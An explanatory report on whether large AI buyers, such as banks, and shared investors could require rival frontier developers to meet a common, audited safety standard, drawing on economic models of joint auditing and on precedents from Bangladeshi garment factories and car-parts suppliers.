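# Can large buyers and shared investors require common AI safety standards from developers?

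## What would it mean for buyers or investors to set an AI safety standard?

Suppose a bank uses AI models from three competing developers to draft customer letters, find faults in its software, and search old contracts. All three agreements expire in the same year. The bank tells each developer that it will renew only if an outside auditor has examined the company's safety practices and passed them, using the same written test for all three. If the developers agree, a private customer has made rivals follow one rule, which people usually expect a government to do.

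The bank is hypothetical, but large companies do buy from several frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). Some investors also own stakes in more than one of them. Both groups control money that the developers want, so either could in principle attach a safety condition to it, though it is much less clear whether they could enforce that condition.

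A bank has ordinary business reasons to try to set a safety standard. John Bailey advises America's AI Deployer Council, a group of seven large companies that use AI, including JPMorgan Chase. *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy* (Mills, 2026) reports his complaint that developers must report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that run on their models. He also worries that a developer might abruptly shut down a model over a safety problem after companies have built it into critical systems. An audit might give the bank some idea beforehand of how likely these problems are, but it wouldn't solve them.

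### Terms

Procurement is choosing suppliers, agreeing terms with them and paying them. A purchase condition is a requirement, such as the bank's audit, that a supplier must meet to win or keep a contract. A standard is a written set of requirements, and it becomes a common standard when several rival developers must meet it and face the same test. Developers already publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. But each developer writes its own, so a bank that asks all three to follow their own frameworks is holding each one to different requirements.

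Conformity assessment is the testing, audit or certification that shows whether a supplier has met a standard. The definition in Electropedia, an online vocabulary of technical terms, covers requirements on a product, process, system, person or body, so an assessor can examine a company and its working methods as well as the model it sells. The assessor need not be independent. BSI, the British standards organisation, says that a first, second or third party can do the work, which here means the developer itself, the bank, or an outsider such as the auditor.

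Gaia-X's *Attestation*, which reproduces wording from the international standard on the subject, notes that a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. If a developer loses its certificate during the contract, the bank can act only if the contract allows it to.

Buyer power has several definitions. Chu, Dobson and Waterson (1998), in a study for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, attribute it to a firm or group of firms that gets better terms from suppliers than other buyers do, or than would be expected under normal competition. The background paper in the OECD's *Buying Power of Multiproduct Retailers* (1999) uses a looser definition, the ability to influence the terms and conditions of a purchase, which covers requiring an audit as well as negotiating a discount.

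Economists also distinguish two kinds of buyer power, as *Purchasing Power and Buyers' Cartels* (May and Lee, 2022) explains. A monopsonist, the only buyer facing many small sellers, pushes the price down by buying less. Bargaining power arises where there are few buyers and few sellers and both sides have some strength, and the buyer uses it by *threatening* to buy less. Frontier AI looks much more like the bargaining case, since it has only a few developers and they are not small.

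The result of a bargain depends on what each side can do if talks fail. If two of the bank's three developers accept the audit, the bank can move its work from the third to them, provided that moving is not too expensive. If all three refuse, the bank has to drop its demand or do without their systems. So buyer power, for safety standards, is a customer's ability to get terms that a supplier would not otherwise offer, because losing the customer would cost the supplier more than accepting those terms.

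In co-investment, several parties, who may be rivals, jointly fund a company or a shared facility and obtain rights in return. For example, Anthropic's backers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with venture capital firms (Fortune, 2026). A common owner is an investor with stakes in two or more competing companies. A common owner could make the same request of several developers, while investors who share a stake in Anthropic alone can at most change Anthropic. A large stake does not always bring a vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, describes a class of shares held mainly by strategic business partners that carries no voting rights except where the law requires them.

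### Writing a standard, adopting one, or asking questions

A very large buyer can write its own standard. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) cites the US Department of Defense, which sets three levels of cybersecurity requirements for its contractors and makes verification mandatory. It also cites Walmart and Apple, whose purchasing rules cover suppliers' labour conditions and environmental performance. Writing its own standard gives the buyer control over the wording, but the buyer needs people who understand the subject well enough to write the rules, and a supplier with many such customers could face different rules from each.

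Adopting someone else's standard takes less work than writing one. The bank names the document in its contract and leaves the technical detail to whoever maintains it. Other banks can name the same document, and one audit can then serve all of them. But the bank also inherits the document's weaknesses, including any that developers argued for when it was written.

Most buyers can ask developers about safety without requiring anything of them. A bank may send each developer a long questionnaire about security and testing, read the replies and file them. This can be useful, and it may embarrass a developer with nothing to say, but the bank has set a requirement only if a bad answer can lose the developer the contract. Lobbying is also different from setting a requirement for developers. The AI Deployer Council wants a stronger voice in Washington's AI policy, and it could succeed by changing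 what the government requires, without any change to its members' purchase contracts.

### Product-level and developer-level safeguards

Suppose that the bank does make the audit a condition. It still has to decide what the auditor should look at.

A product-level safeguard is a protection that a developer can sell to one customer without providing it to others. For example, the developer might delete a bank's prompts after thirty days while keeping other customers' prompts for longer. It might also stop the bank's AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, from sending data outside the bank's network.

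A developer-level safeguard concerns how the developer trains, secures or internally uses its models. Examples include protecting a model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model, against theft, and testing a new model for dangerous capabilities before the developer's own staff start to use it. A developer cannot secure a shared set of weights for only one customer, such as a bank. Securing them benefits every customer, as well as organizations that have never bought anything from the developer, such as a hospital.

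Developer-level safeguards are harder to buy, even where they are worth more to society, because each customer would prefer that another customer spend the money and risk a quarrel with the supplier. Economists call it free riding when someone benefits from a safeguard that others paid for or took risks to obtain.

Some evidence suggests that buyers react to product-level matters without any coordination. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi lists data-retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons for the company's rough third quarter of 2026. This is weak evidence, because it is one person's reading and thezvi also blames unpopular models and a strong competitor. Still, customers can read a data-retention policy and object to it, whereas a bank can hardly leave a developer over poor protection of its model weights if the bank never learns of the problem.

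Developers face a similar problem among themselves. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that its own approach may not fully reduce. On thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators (outside examiners who work inside the company) whether or not its rivals do, but it will not slow its development alone because it thinks any slowdown must apply across the industry. A developer in that position might welcome a common standard that it would never impose on itself alone, but it might also use the lack of one as an excuse for not slowing down.

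### The supply chain

The companies that stand between a silicon chip and the bank come in roughly this order:

1. Chip makers design and manufacture the processors. Nvidia designs many of those that AI developers use, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures advanced chips.
2. Cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, fill data centres with these chips and rent out the computing capacity.
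3. Frontier developers use that capacity to train and run their models.
4. Software firms build products on the models, for example an assistant that sorts loan applications.
5. Business users, such as the bank, buy those products, or buy access to a model directly.

The bank may therefore have no contract with the developer whose model it uses. If it buys the loan assistant from a software firm, its audit requirement binds only that firm, unless the contract includes a flow-down clause, which requires the firm to impose the same requirement on its own suppliers. The software firm may also change the model its product uses. Stan (2026) reports in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that Microsoft has begun to route some app features to its in-house MAI models instead of those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A bank that used such a feature after checking OpenAI's audit would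 need to check Microsoft's as well.

Developers also commit very large sums to suppliers further up this chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion, over terms extending into 2029, for computing capacity from SpaceXAI, which develops the rival Grok models. A cloud provider's hold over a developer differs from a bank's because the bank can only take its business elsewhere, while the cloud provider supplies the computing capacity without which the developer has no product.

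The tidy order of the list breaks down once one asks which company does what, because the largest firms occupy several places in it. Microsoft is the clearest case:

- It is Anthropic's supplier. The German article *Microsoft Aktie* reports that Anthropic has committed at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft's cloud services between November 2026 and June 2033, whether or not it uses all the capacity.
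- It is a customer, since it has used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models inside its own apps.
- It is an investor in Anthropic.
- It is a rival, both through its MAI models and because Anthropic now sells office tools, including a spreadsheet, that compete with Microsoft's.

Amazon and Google have a similar mix of roles, since both back Anthropic and supply it with computing capacity. NDTV Profit reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the major cloud providers also compete with it through their own models and might favour those models in pricing, placement or access to capacity. Placement is a concern because these companies also offer Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers.

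The OECD paper describes how supermarkets began selling their own brands decades ago and so became competitors of the manufacturers whose goods they stocked. It suggests that own brands could increase a retailer's buyer power. By the same reasoning, Microsoft can more credibly threaten to stop buying another company's model when it has one of its own. But a company that both buys and develops models has mixed motives. It might demand an audit partly to burden a competitor, or avoid asking for one because its own models would then have to pass it too.

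### The case for governing AI through markets

Tomei and colleagues argue that market pressure of this sort can improve AI safety through four mechanisms. Insurance spreads risk and puts a price on it. Auditing reveals information that a company would otherwise keep private. Procurement turns customers' demands into written requirements. Due diligence, the checks that investors make before they commit money, steers capital towards some companies rather than others. A developer that lowers its risks should get cheaper capital and more contracts, and its competitors should then notice and copy it.

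The paper expresses the buyer's side of this with a formula for risk-adjusted value:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

E(X) is the average return the buyer expects from an AI system, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return, which measures how widely it might vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes the variation. In an invented example, the bank expects an average return of $10 million a year from each of two models, with a standard deviation of $2 million for one and $6 million for the other. If λ is 0.5, the steadier model is worth $9 million to the bank and the riskier one $7 million. The bank should be willing to pay up to $2 million a year more for the steadier model, which gives a developer a reason to supply it.

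The formula's weak point is E(X), which, according to the paper, covers the buyer's private returns and leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately includes it. If thieves copy a model's weights and use them to attack a hospital in another country, the bank's E(X) may not change at all. So the formula gives a good reason to pay for product-level safeguards and a much weaker reason to pay for developer-level ones. There is still some reason to pay for the latter, since a serious incident could also lead a developer to shut down the model the bank depends on.

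In a second formula, Tomei and colleagues let λ change as the gap between what developers know and what buyers know grows. The change can go either way, because some buyers become too cautious when they know little and others become reckless. The paper does not establish which effect will be stronger. Tomei and colleagues propose standardised disclosure, so that an investor or a bank can compare developers on the same measures. They cite ESG funds, which select investments on environmental, social and governance grounds, as a warning. Inconsistent measures there encouraged companies to look responsible without changing much, and Tomei and colleagues fear similar "safety washing" in AI. This is a fairly strong argument for a common standard over separate promises.

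The paper's examples give the argument mixed support. The US military, with an annual budget of $916 billion, can shape what its contractors do, but no bank buys on that scale. The main investor example is BP, where the paper credits shareholders with forcing better disclosure and safety after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. By then the company had lost 55% of its market value. The example is evidence that investors respond to disasters, but it is poor evidence that they prevent them, which is most of what people want from a safety standard for frontier AI.

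The paper also calculates that 1% of the roughly $33 trillion that hedge funds, private equity firms, sovereign wealth funds and US pension funds manage is $330 billion. That is thousands of times the $46 million that the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023. The figure measures how much money exists, not whether fund managers would want to use it this way.

Tomei and colleagues want these mechanisms to work alongside regulation, and do not claim that market forces alone can adequately protect society. The stronger claim considered here is that buyers or investors can get rival frontier developers to meet the same developer-level standard where no law requires it. They would do this by making contracts or funding conditional on meeting the standard, with the same check for each developer. The claim fails if developers can do without the money, if nobody can tell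 whether they have complied, or if every bank waits for another to go first.

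## Why would rival suppliers adopt one standard because customers ask for it?

Suppose one of the bank's three developers is deciding whether to accept the outside audit. Its managers have a reason to accept it if refusing would reduce the company's profit more than complying would, even if they think the audit is pointless.

### The supplier's calculation

The profit that the developer should expect to lose by refusing is:

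expected loss = revenue × profit margin × share of revenue from the buyers who insist × chance that they leave × share of the lost sales that it cannot replace

In an invented example, the developer has revenue of $10 billion a year and makes 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. The bank and the other buyers who insist on the audit account for 20% of its revenue, and there is a 30% chance they will leave if it refuses. If it can't replace any of the lost sales, refusing would reduce its expected profit by $300 million a year. If the audit and the changes it requires would cost $200 million a year, the developer should comply.

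If the insisting buyers make up 60% of revenue, the expected loss rises to $900 million. If they make up only 20%, and the developer can resell 90% of the computing capacity they free up by leaving at the same price, the expected loss falls to $30 million and the developer should refuse. It should refuse even if it is certain that these buyers will leave, since losing all of them would cost it only $100 million. So a developer with other customers waiting for capacity can ignore a group of buyers that would worry a developer with idle machines.

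The chance that buyers leave also depends on what the other developers do. Suppose it is 5% while both rivals refuse the audit, because buyers have no audited supplier to switch to, and 30% once one rival accepts. At 5% the expected loss is $50 million, so each developer is right to refuse as long as the others do. Once one accepts, the others should too. The buyers may only need to persuade one developer, probably the one that already does most of what the audit checks, and they could offer it extra business for accepting first.

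Developers could also agree on a standard among themselves, but this might weaken their efforts. Schinkel and Treuren, in *Corporate Social Responsibility*, model competing firms whose customers will pay more for responsibly made products. They find that firms make less effort when they agree on how responsible to be than when they compete, because they no longer need to outdo each other. In the laboratory experiment in *Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility* (2024), letting firms coordinate made no significant difference overall to the share of fair goods traded. Neither work concerns AI, but they suggest that buyers should choose the standard themselves and treat it as a minimum, so that a developer can still win customers by exceeding it.

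The developer can also offer buyers something cheaper than the safeguard. Tomei and colleagues report that AI providers have resorted to unlimited indemnities, promises to cover a customer's losses without a cap, to keep up their sales. The bank may like an indemnity at least as much as a safeguard, but the indemnity doesn't help a hospital that thieves attack with stolen model weights.

### One practice for everyone, or a separate version

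A developer that gives in to a customer's demand will look for the cheapest way to meet it. Suppose the bank wants its prompts deleted after thirty days. A separate deletion setting for the customers who insist costs the developer $10 million a year, while deleting everyone's prompts costs $80 million, because the developer uses the other prompts to improve its products. It will offer the separate setting. If the separate setting cost more, the developer would delete every customer's prompts after thirty days, including those of customers who never asked. This becomes more likely as more customers insist, because the developer then saves less by keeping the old practice for the rest.

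In a review of research on regulation, Schneiberg and Bartley (2008) list market-driven "trading up" among the newer ideas about how rules spread between countries. In the usual example, a manufacturer must meet strict rules in one large market and finds it cheaper to build all its products to those rules than to run two production lines.

A developer generally can't provide developer-level safeguards, such as the protection of a model's weights, to one customer alone. To meet one customer's request, it would have to change the whole company's practice, which makes it more likely to refuse.

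A developer that accepts the standard might still apply it narrowly. It could test the model the bank buys while its own staff use a newer, untested model. If the bank's contract covers only the model it buys, the developer has still met its terms.

### Free riding among buyers

So far the buyers have acted as one group. Now suppose that better protection of a developer's weights is worth $20 million to each of ten buyers, and that getting it costs $60 million in total. The cost might be a higher price, or the expense of moving work to another developer until the first one agrees to provide it.

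No buyer would pay alone, because it would spend $60 million to gain $20 million. If all ten buyers split the cost, each pays $6 million and has a net gain of $14 million. But if the other nine pay, the tenth gains the full $20 million without paying. If every buyer reasons this way, nobody pays, and together they give up a net gain of $140 million.

Not all ten buyers need to take part. Four could pay $15 million each and still gain $5 million each. If each of the four signs only on condition that the other three also sign, none gains by pulling out, because it would save $15 million but lose a safeguard worth $20 million. The other six get the benefit without paying, which is unfair but doesn't prevent the deal. Finding the four is harder, because each buyer would rather be one of the six and can claim that the safeguard is worth much less to it than it really is.

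Free riding also weakens the buyers' threat. The developer in the first example faced a 30% chance that buyers would leave. If it learns that each buyer hopes the others will leave instead, it may put the chance at 5% and refuse to adopt the standard.

Competition between buyers can further discourage them from auditing a supplier they share. Chen, Qi and Dawande's *Supplier Centrality and Auditing Priority in Socially-Responsible Supply Chains* models competing firms with a shared supplier. The firms avoid auditing it, even though doing so would raise their combined profit, unless they form a stable coalition and divide the cost fairly. Frontier developers each supply a very large number of firms, so a bank that pays to inspect one also helps rival banks that use it.

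### Why buyers would care about harm to others

The idea that large customers can restrain large suppliers dates back at least to 1952, when the economist Galbraith argued in *American Capitalism* that the best answer to economic power is to build countervailing power on the other side of the market. His examples include trade unions facing employers and chain stores facing big food companies. The economist George Stigler criticised the idea in 1954, and economists still disagree about whether large retailers pass their discounts on to shoppers.

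The same problem is worse for safety. A chain store wants cheap food for its own benefit, and shoppers gain if it passes on some of the saving. In the earlier example, the hospital's interests have no such link to the bank's. Galbraith's argument explains how a large buyer gets better terms, but not why it would use its bargaining power to get terms that mainly help outsiders.

Vandenbergh (2007) offers a possible reason in *The New Wal-Mart Effect*. He argues that networks of private contracts perform some of the environmental functions of public regulation. More than half of the largest firms in the eight retail and industrial sectors he studied impose environmental requirements on their suppliers. On his account, these firms face social, economic and legal pressure to protect the environment, and they pass it on to suppliers through their contracts. Vanderbilt University's public summary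 of the research, also titled *The New Wal-Mart Effect* (2007), adds that American consumers can use their spending to persuade retailers to ask more of foreign suppliers. Shoppers' anger can therefore give a retailer a reason to act on a distant factory's pollution, even if the pollution never affects the retailer directly.

Vandenbergh (2013) later described this in *Private Environmental Governance* as using private standards, monitoring and enforcement to pursue public ends. By then the United States had not passed a major new federal environmental statute in more than two decades, and private rules had filled some of the gap.

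This is good evidence that large buyers will write requirements to benefit people outside the contract. It is weaker evidence that suppliers obey them, because a count of contracts doesn't measure pollution. The pressure also has to reach the buyer. A bank's customers would need to blame the bank for its AI developer's poor security, but most will never learn which developer it uses.

### Auditing a shared supplier

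In *Improving Supplier Compliance Through Joint and Shared Audits with Collective Penalty*, Caro, Chintapalli and colleagues (2018) calculate what buyers gain by auditing factory safety together. Their model has two identical buyers and one supplier.

Each buyer chooses an audit level z, the chance that its audit catches a violation if there is one. The supplier chooses a compliance level x, the chance that it meets the rules. The audit costs αz² and compliance costs γx², so each further improvement costs more than the last. A supplier that fails a buyer's audit loses the payment w and a further g because the contract ends. A buyer that fails to catch a violation expects damage d, because the public may find out. The buyer's profit margin on the product is m.

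If the buyers audit separately, the supplier's compliance level settles at:

x = r(d − m) / (α + r(d − m)), where r = (w + g) / 2γ

If they carry out one joint audit, split its cost and both reject a supplier that fails, it settles at:

x = 2r(d − m) / (α + 2r(d − m))

Caro and colleagues draw some of their graphs with w = 900, g = 1,000, d = 1,000, m = 900 and γ = 800. With an audit cost α of 100, compliance is about 54% under separate audits and 70% under a joint audit. Each buyer's profit rises from about 448 to 608, while the supplier's falls from about 1,167 to 1,070. If each buyer paid the supplier 50, all three companies would be better off than under separate audits.

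Caro and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the collective penalty, since a supplier that fails the joint audit loses both customers. In their equations, however, the joint audit has exactly the same effect as halving the cost of separate audits, because a supplier expects to lose as much by risking two customers in one audit as by risking one customer in each of two audits. The collective penalty could matter more for an AI developer, which might easily resell the capacity one bank gives up but struggle to replace twenty banks in the same month.

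Buyers can also audit separately and share the results. Companies in other industries already do this through a platform called Sedex. ISHN's *Sustainability audit fatigue leads to cooperation between competitors* reports that they use it partly to cut costs. In the model, buyers who share results audit less, because each can rely on the other's audits. Compliance often rises anyway, because a supplier loses both buyers if either one finds a failure. But compliance can fall if audits are cheap and complying is expensive compared with the penalty. With γ raised to 1,500, this happens when α is below about 17.6. Audits of frontier developers are unlikely to be cheap, so this risk may not apply to them.

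Caro and colleagues assume that the damage d a buyer avoids by rejecting a supplier is larger than the margin m it gives up. Otherwise, the buyer has no reason to audit, whether alone or with others. This assumption is reasonable for a clothing brand whose supplier's factory collapses, but it is the one most likely to fail for AI. If a developer's model weights are stolen, most of the damage could fall on outsiders. The bank's own damage may then be no larger than its margin, in which case it would skip the audit.

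A buyer may also choose not to look for violations. In *Social Responsibility Auditing in Supply Chain Networks*, a buyer that finds a violation has to correct it or drop the supplier. Both can be expensive, so after dropping some suppliers the buyer may stop auditing and tolerate any remaining violations. A bank that has built its customer service around one developer's model would have a similar incentive not to audit that developer.

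Fang and Cho (2020), in *Cooperative approaches to managing suppliers*, study a market with many competing buyers, where one firm's violation can hurt or help the others. If one bank's AI supplier leaks customer records, people may lose trust in every bank that uses AI, or they may move their accounts to a rival. Fang and Cho find that firms have a reason to cooperate when others' violations hurt them. But neither joint auditing nor sharing results necessarily makes suppliers more responsible, especially when firms can profit from a rival's scandal. They advise monitoring how hard buyers audit in markets where competition is fierce and consumers readily switch brands. So a coalition of buyers may itself need to be inspected, which adds to the cost of setting one up.

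### When suppliers hide violations

In Caro and colleagues' model, the supplier either meets the rules or breaks them, and makes no effort to deceive the auditor. *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*, by Plambeck and Taylor, lets the supplier divide its effort between preventing harm and hiding it. Taylor's examples from factories, reported by Newswise, include software that produces two sets of reports and hidden pipes that carry away wastewater.

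More auditing gives a supplier more reason both to prevent violations and to hide them, but a supplier that can hide violations has less reason to prevent them. In a hypothetical example, an auditor has a 30% chance of finding a violation that isn't concealed, and the supplier successfully conceals 20% of its violations, so the auditor catches 24% of them. The buyer then doubles the chance of detection to 60%, and the supplier responds by improving its concealment, which now works 70% of the time. The auditor catches only 18% of violations, so the supplier has less reason to prevent them than before.

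Plambeck and Taylor identify a "backfiring condition" under which more auditing makes a supplier take less care. Whether it holds depends on how quickly hiding problems becomes more expensive as the supplier does more of it. A simpler test is whether the supplier is likely to hide problems from the auditor successfully. When the condition holds, publicising bad audit reports also reduces care, and penalties for deceiving an auditor may be counterproductive too. Paying the supplier less makes it take more care, contrary to the usual assumption that lower pay leads suppliers to cut corners.

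Plambeck and Taylor offer only anecdotal evidence that the condition is common, so their result doesn't show that audits usually backfire. Global buyers of manufactured goods still rely heavily on them. Re:Structure Lab's *Cooperation and Punishment in Private Regulation of Labor Standards* notes that nobody has significantly scaled up an alternative, despite long-standing complaints. Plambeck and Taylor's result does mean the number of audits is a poor measure of safety. A developer controls most of the records an auditor would read, and it could show the auditor a carefully prepared model while its researchers work with another. Before the bank pays for more frequent audits, it should find out whether the auditor could detect this.

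### Requirements on the wrong company

Even an honest audit requirement could reduce safety if the bank imposes it only on the software firm that sells it the loan assistant, and not on the developer whose model the assistant uses. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could happen in a model of regulation. A buyer's requirement could work in a similar way.

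In the model, the developer first chooses how safe to make its general-purpose AI. A specialist, such as the software firm, then adapts the system and can make it safer. A safer final product earns more revenue, which the two companies split in proportions they agreed on beforehand. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's system, the specialist's finished product, or both, and a company that can't profitably meet its minimum stays out of the market.

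In the simplest version, every cost and revenue parameter equals 1. If the two companies split the revenue equally, the model gives these results:

| Minimum safety required | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 from the specialist only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
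| 0.50 from the developer and 1.00 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no minimum, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25 to the product's safety. When the specialist alone has to reach 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety because it knows the specialist will make up the difference. The specialist does nearly twice as much work for almost no profit, and the product ends up slightly less safe than before. With a minimum of 0.38, the developer also stops spending, and safety falls by about a quarter.

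Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak requirement on the specialist will backfire in this way whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. The proof covers the version of the model in which the companies invest only in safety. A requirement can reduce safety only if it is below the level the companies would have reached without it.

In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies make more money. They wouldn't reach this result without a requirement, because the specialist moves last. Even if it had promised to add 0.50, it would earn more by adding only 0.25 once the developer had done its share, and the developer knows this. The required minimum makes the specialist's promise believable. Laufer and colleagues prove that suitable small increases in both companies' safety contributions always leave both better off, as long as neither takes all the revenue. They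 also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety, and again found that requirements backfired in some cases and improved the outcome in others.

Some of the model's assumptions also hold for purchase conditions. The developer trains its AI model before the software firm builds on it, and buyers can announce a requirement before the next AI model is ready. Both companies' incomes depend on the final product, although the software firm may pay the developer per use instead of giving it a share of revenue.

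The model's penalty is a poor match for customer requirements. In the model, a company that breaks the regulator's rule can't sell at all, whereas a developer that refuses the bank's audit loses only the customers who insist on it. If those customers account for 20% of its revenue and it can resell most of the capacity, it may ignore the requirement. The model also has only one developer. If there were three, a software firm under pressure could move to whichever developer does more of the safety work, which would probably make the requirement less likely to backfire.

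In the model, safety is also a single quantity that either company can add to. This is true of some product-level safeguards. For example, either the developer or the software firm could build a filter that stops an assistant from revealing customers' account details. But the software firm can't guard the developer's weights, so requiring it to do so achieves nothing without a flow-down clause.

### Conditions for a common standard

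Taken together, these models suggest that buyers could get rival developers to adopt the same developer-level standard if:

- **The threat is large enough.** The buyers who insist must account for more profit than the standard costs, after allowing for the capacity that a developer could resell to others.
- **Buyers can leave.** At least one developer must accept the standard, and moving work to it must be affordable.
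- **Enough buyers commit together.** Each needs to know that the others will also pay, and the group must be able to cover the cost without the buyers who stay out.
- **Buyers suffer when a safeguard fails.** Their own losses, including those caused by angry customers or regulators, must be greater than the profit they give up by rejecting a developer.
- **Auditors can find what a developer hides.** Otherwise stricter audits may mainly produce better concealment.
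- **The requirement reaches the developer.** It must cover the developer's internal practice as well as the product, and asking for too little from a software firm could be worse than asking for nothing.

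## What happened when buyers in other industries set common standards?

Buyers in several other industries have made rival suppliers follow one set of rules. Carmakers did this for parts, retailers for food, clothing brands for factory buildings, and payment card companies for data security. The number of certificates shows how many suppliers accepted a standard, but not whether it made anyone safer. The evidence on safety is much better in some of these industries than in others.

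### Clothing factories in Bangladesh

Bangladesh is the world's second-largest exporter of clothing, after China. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building, which housed five garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Many large Western buyers were already monitoring their Bangladeshi suppliers, each through its own programme.

After the collapse, the buyers formed two groups. According to NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza*, H&M, Primark and other European companies joined with trade unions in the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, while Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Bangladesh’s garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences* reports that the Accord had 220 member companies and the Alliance had 29.

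*Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) emphasises that the Accord is legally binding, gives workers' representatives real power in its governance, and obliges brands to stop buying from unsafe factories. A brand that kept buying from a cheap, dangerous factory would break a contract, which makes free riding harder. But several US retailers refused to sign because unions took part and because the agreement subjected buyers to binding arbitration, according to *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024). They formed the Alliance instead.

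Both groups inspected factories and oversaw repairs. Between them they covered 60–70% of the sector, and the government was responsible for the rest.

A factory that failed to comply with the Alliance's programmes lost all 29 customers at once, which is the collective penalty in Caro and colleagues' model of joint audits. The Alliance suspended 179 factories over five and a half years, from a supplier base of 600 to 700. According to an article on the LSE blog site, managers said they had "no choice" but to comply, and participation in the two groups was almost a licence to export to Europe and the United States.

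Boudreau ran a randomised experiment with the Alliance to find out what this kind of pressure achieves. The Alliance helped to fund the research but had no right to review it. After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh passed a law that requires factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. The government did little to enforce the law, so the Alliance enforced it instead. From 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers in total, Boudreau randomly chose 41 to enter the Alliance's programme while the other 43 waited.

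In each chosen factory, committee members received two days of training and wrote an action plan. The Alliance then monitored the committee for six months by email, phone and visits. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence moved closer to suspension. Researchers visited every factory before the programme, about five months later, and again after nine or ten months.

At the second visit, 56% of the committees in the programme had carried out at least one risk assessment, compared with 15% of other committees. The programme raised an index of compliance with the committee law by 0.22 standard deviations and an index of safety conditions and awareness by 0.16. Workers were more likely to wear protective equipment and to use machines with proper guards. In the 62 factories with usable records, visits to factory clinics fell by 15–16%, from roughly 11 to 9 a day for every 1,000 workers,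 although this estimate is less certain. Boudreau found no detectable harm to wages, employment or productivity.

Boudreau describes the safety gains as small. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in the better-managed factories and by a statistically insignificant 0.08 in the rest. A few months after the intensive monitoring ended, compliance was still higher than in the control group, but the difference in safety had halved and was no longer statistically significant. The programme also didn't speed up building repairs, which often cost far more than holding meetings and writing risk assessments.

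The Alliance's records were also unreliable. By the second visit, 36 factories had taken part in the programme. At 13 of them, the records showed a risk assessment that the committee had never carried out. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. The Alliance represented 29 large buyers and could credibly threaten suspension, but it still received false evidence about a fairly simple task. An AI developer's internal testing would be much harder to check.

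The experiment compares more enforcement with less, because all 84 factories already supplied Alliance members and faced the Alliance's building inspections. It can't show how much safer the Alliance made the whole industry, and it didn't study the Accord's members. It also can't show an effect on deaths, since none occurred in these factories during the study.

Boudreau also cites Amengual and Distelhorst, who found that a failing audit grade improved compliance among Gap's suppliers if the factory also risked losing orders. This fits the supplier's calculation described earlier, since a factory loses little from a bad grade if the orders keep coming.

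Factories paid much of the cost of the new rules. The LSE article reports that buyers paid firms lower prices while the firms' costs rose. A policy brief by the International Growth Centre (2025) describes buyers' threats as an important means of pressure, but warns that buyers shouldn't be able to use the same power to push prices down.

The response to the disaster may also have reduced employment. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* compares Bangladesh with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other cases chosen to resemble it before the disaster. It estimates that the reaction to Rana Plaza left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment workers by 2017. These estimates don't isolate the effect of the buyers' agreements, because Western governments also withdrew trade benefits after the disasters and Bangladesh changed its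 labour law in the same year.

The Bangladeshi case is encouraging for AI in one respect, because the brands acted to protect people who were neither their customers nor their employees. They did so because journalists and campaigners could name the companies whose clothes came from the building. But a bank's customers would find it harder to connect the bank with a theft of model weights. The clothing buyers also had thousands of factories to choose from, so they could suspend 179 and still fill their shops. A bank that suspended one of its three AI developers would lose a third of its AI suppliers.

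### Car parts

Chrysler, Ford and General Motors once ran separate quality systems for their suppliers, each with its own assessment documents, as *Trends in Teaching Supplier Quality Assurance in the Global Automotive Industry* explains. A company that sold brake parts to all three had to satisfy all three systems, even where their requirements were much the same.

Suppliers pushed for change. According to LIMSWiki's *ISO/TS 16949*, a group of parts suppliers raised the matter with carmakers' vice presidents at a conference in June 1988. SRI's *The QS-9000 Standard is Obsolete*, a history by a certification company, dates the start of the joint standard to more than four years later, in late 1992, when purchasing and quality executives from the three companies took it up.

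The carmakers based their rules on existing documents. Carraher and Ross, in *QS-9000*, describe how the standard merged the three companies' manuals, with advice from several truck manufacturers. It included the full text of ISO 9001, a general international standard for quality management, and added more than 100 requirements that an auditor could check. Banks that adopt an existing AI standard could likewise add requirements based on their own business.

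Outside certification firms, known as registrars, audited the suppliers. Because auditors and suppliers can read the same sentence differently, a joint industry group published official interpretations of unclear wording. An AI standard would need a similar process, since terms such as "dangerous capability" are far more open to interpretation than the size of a bolt.

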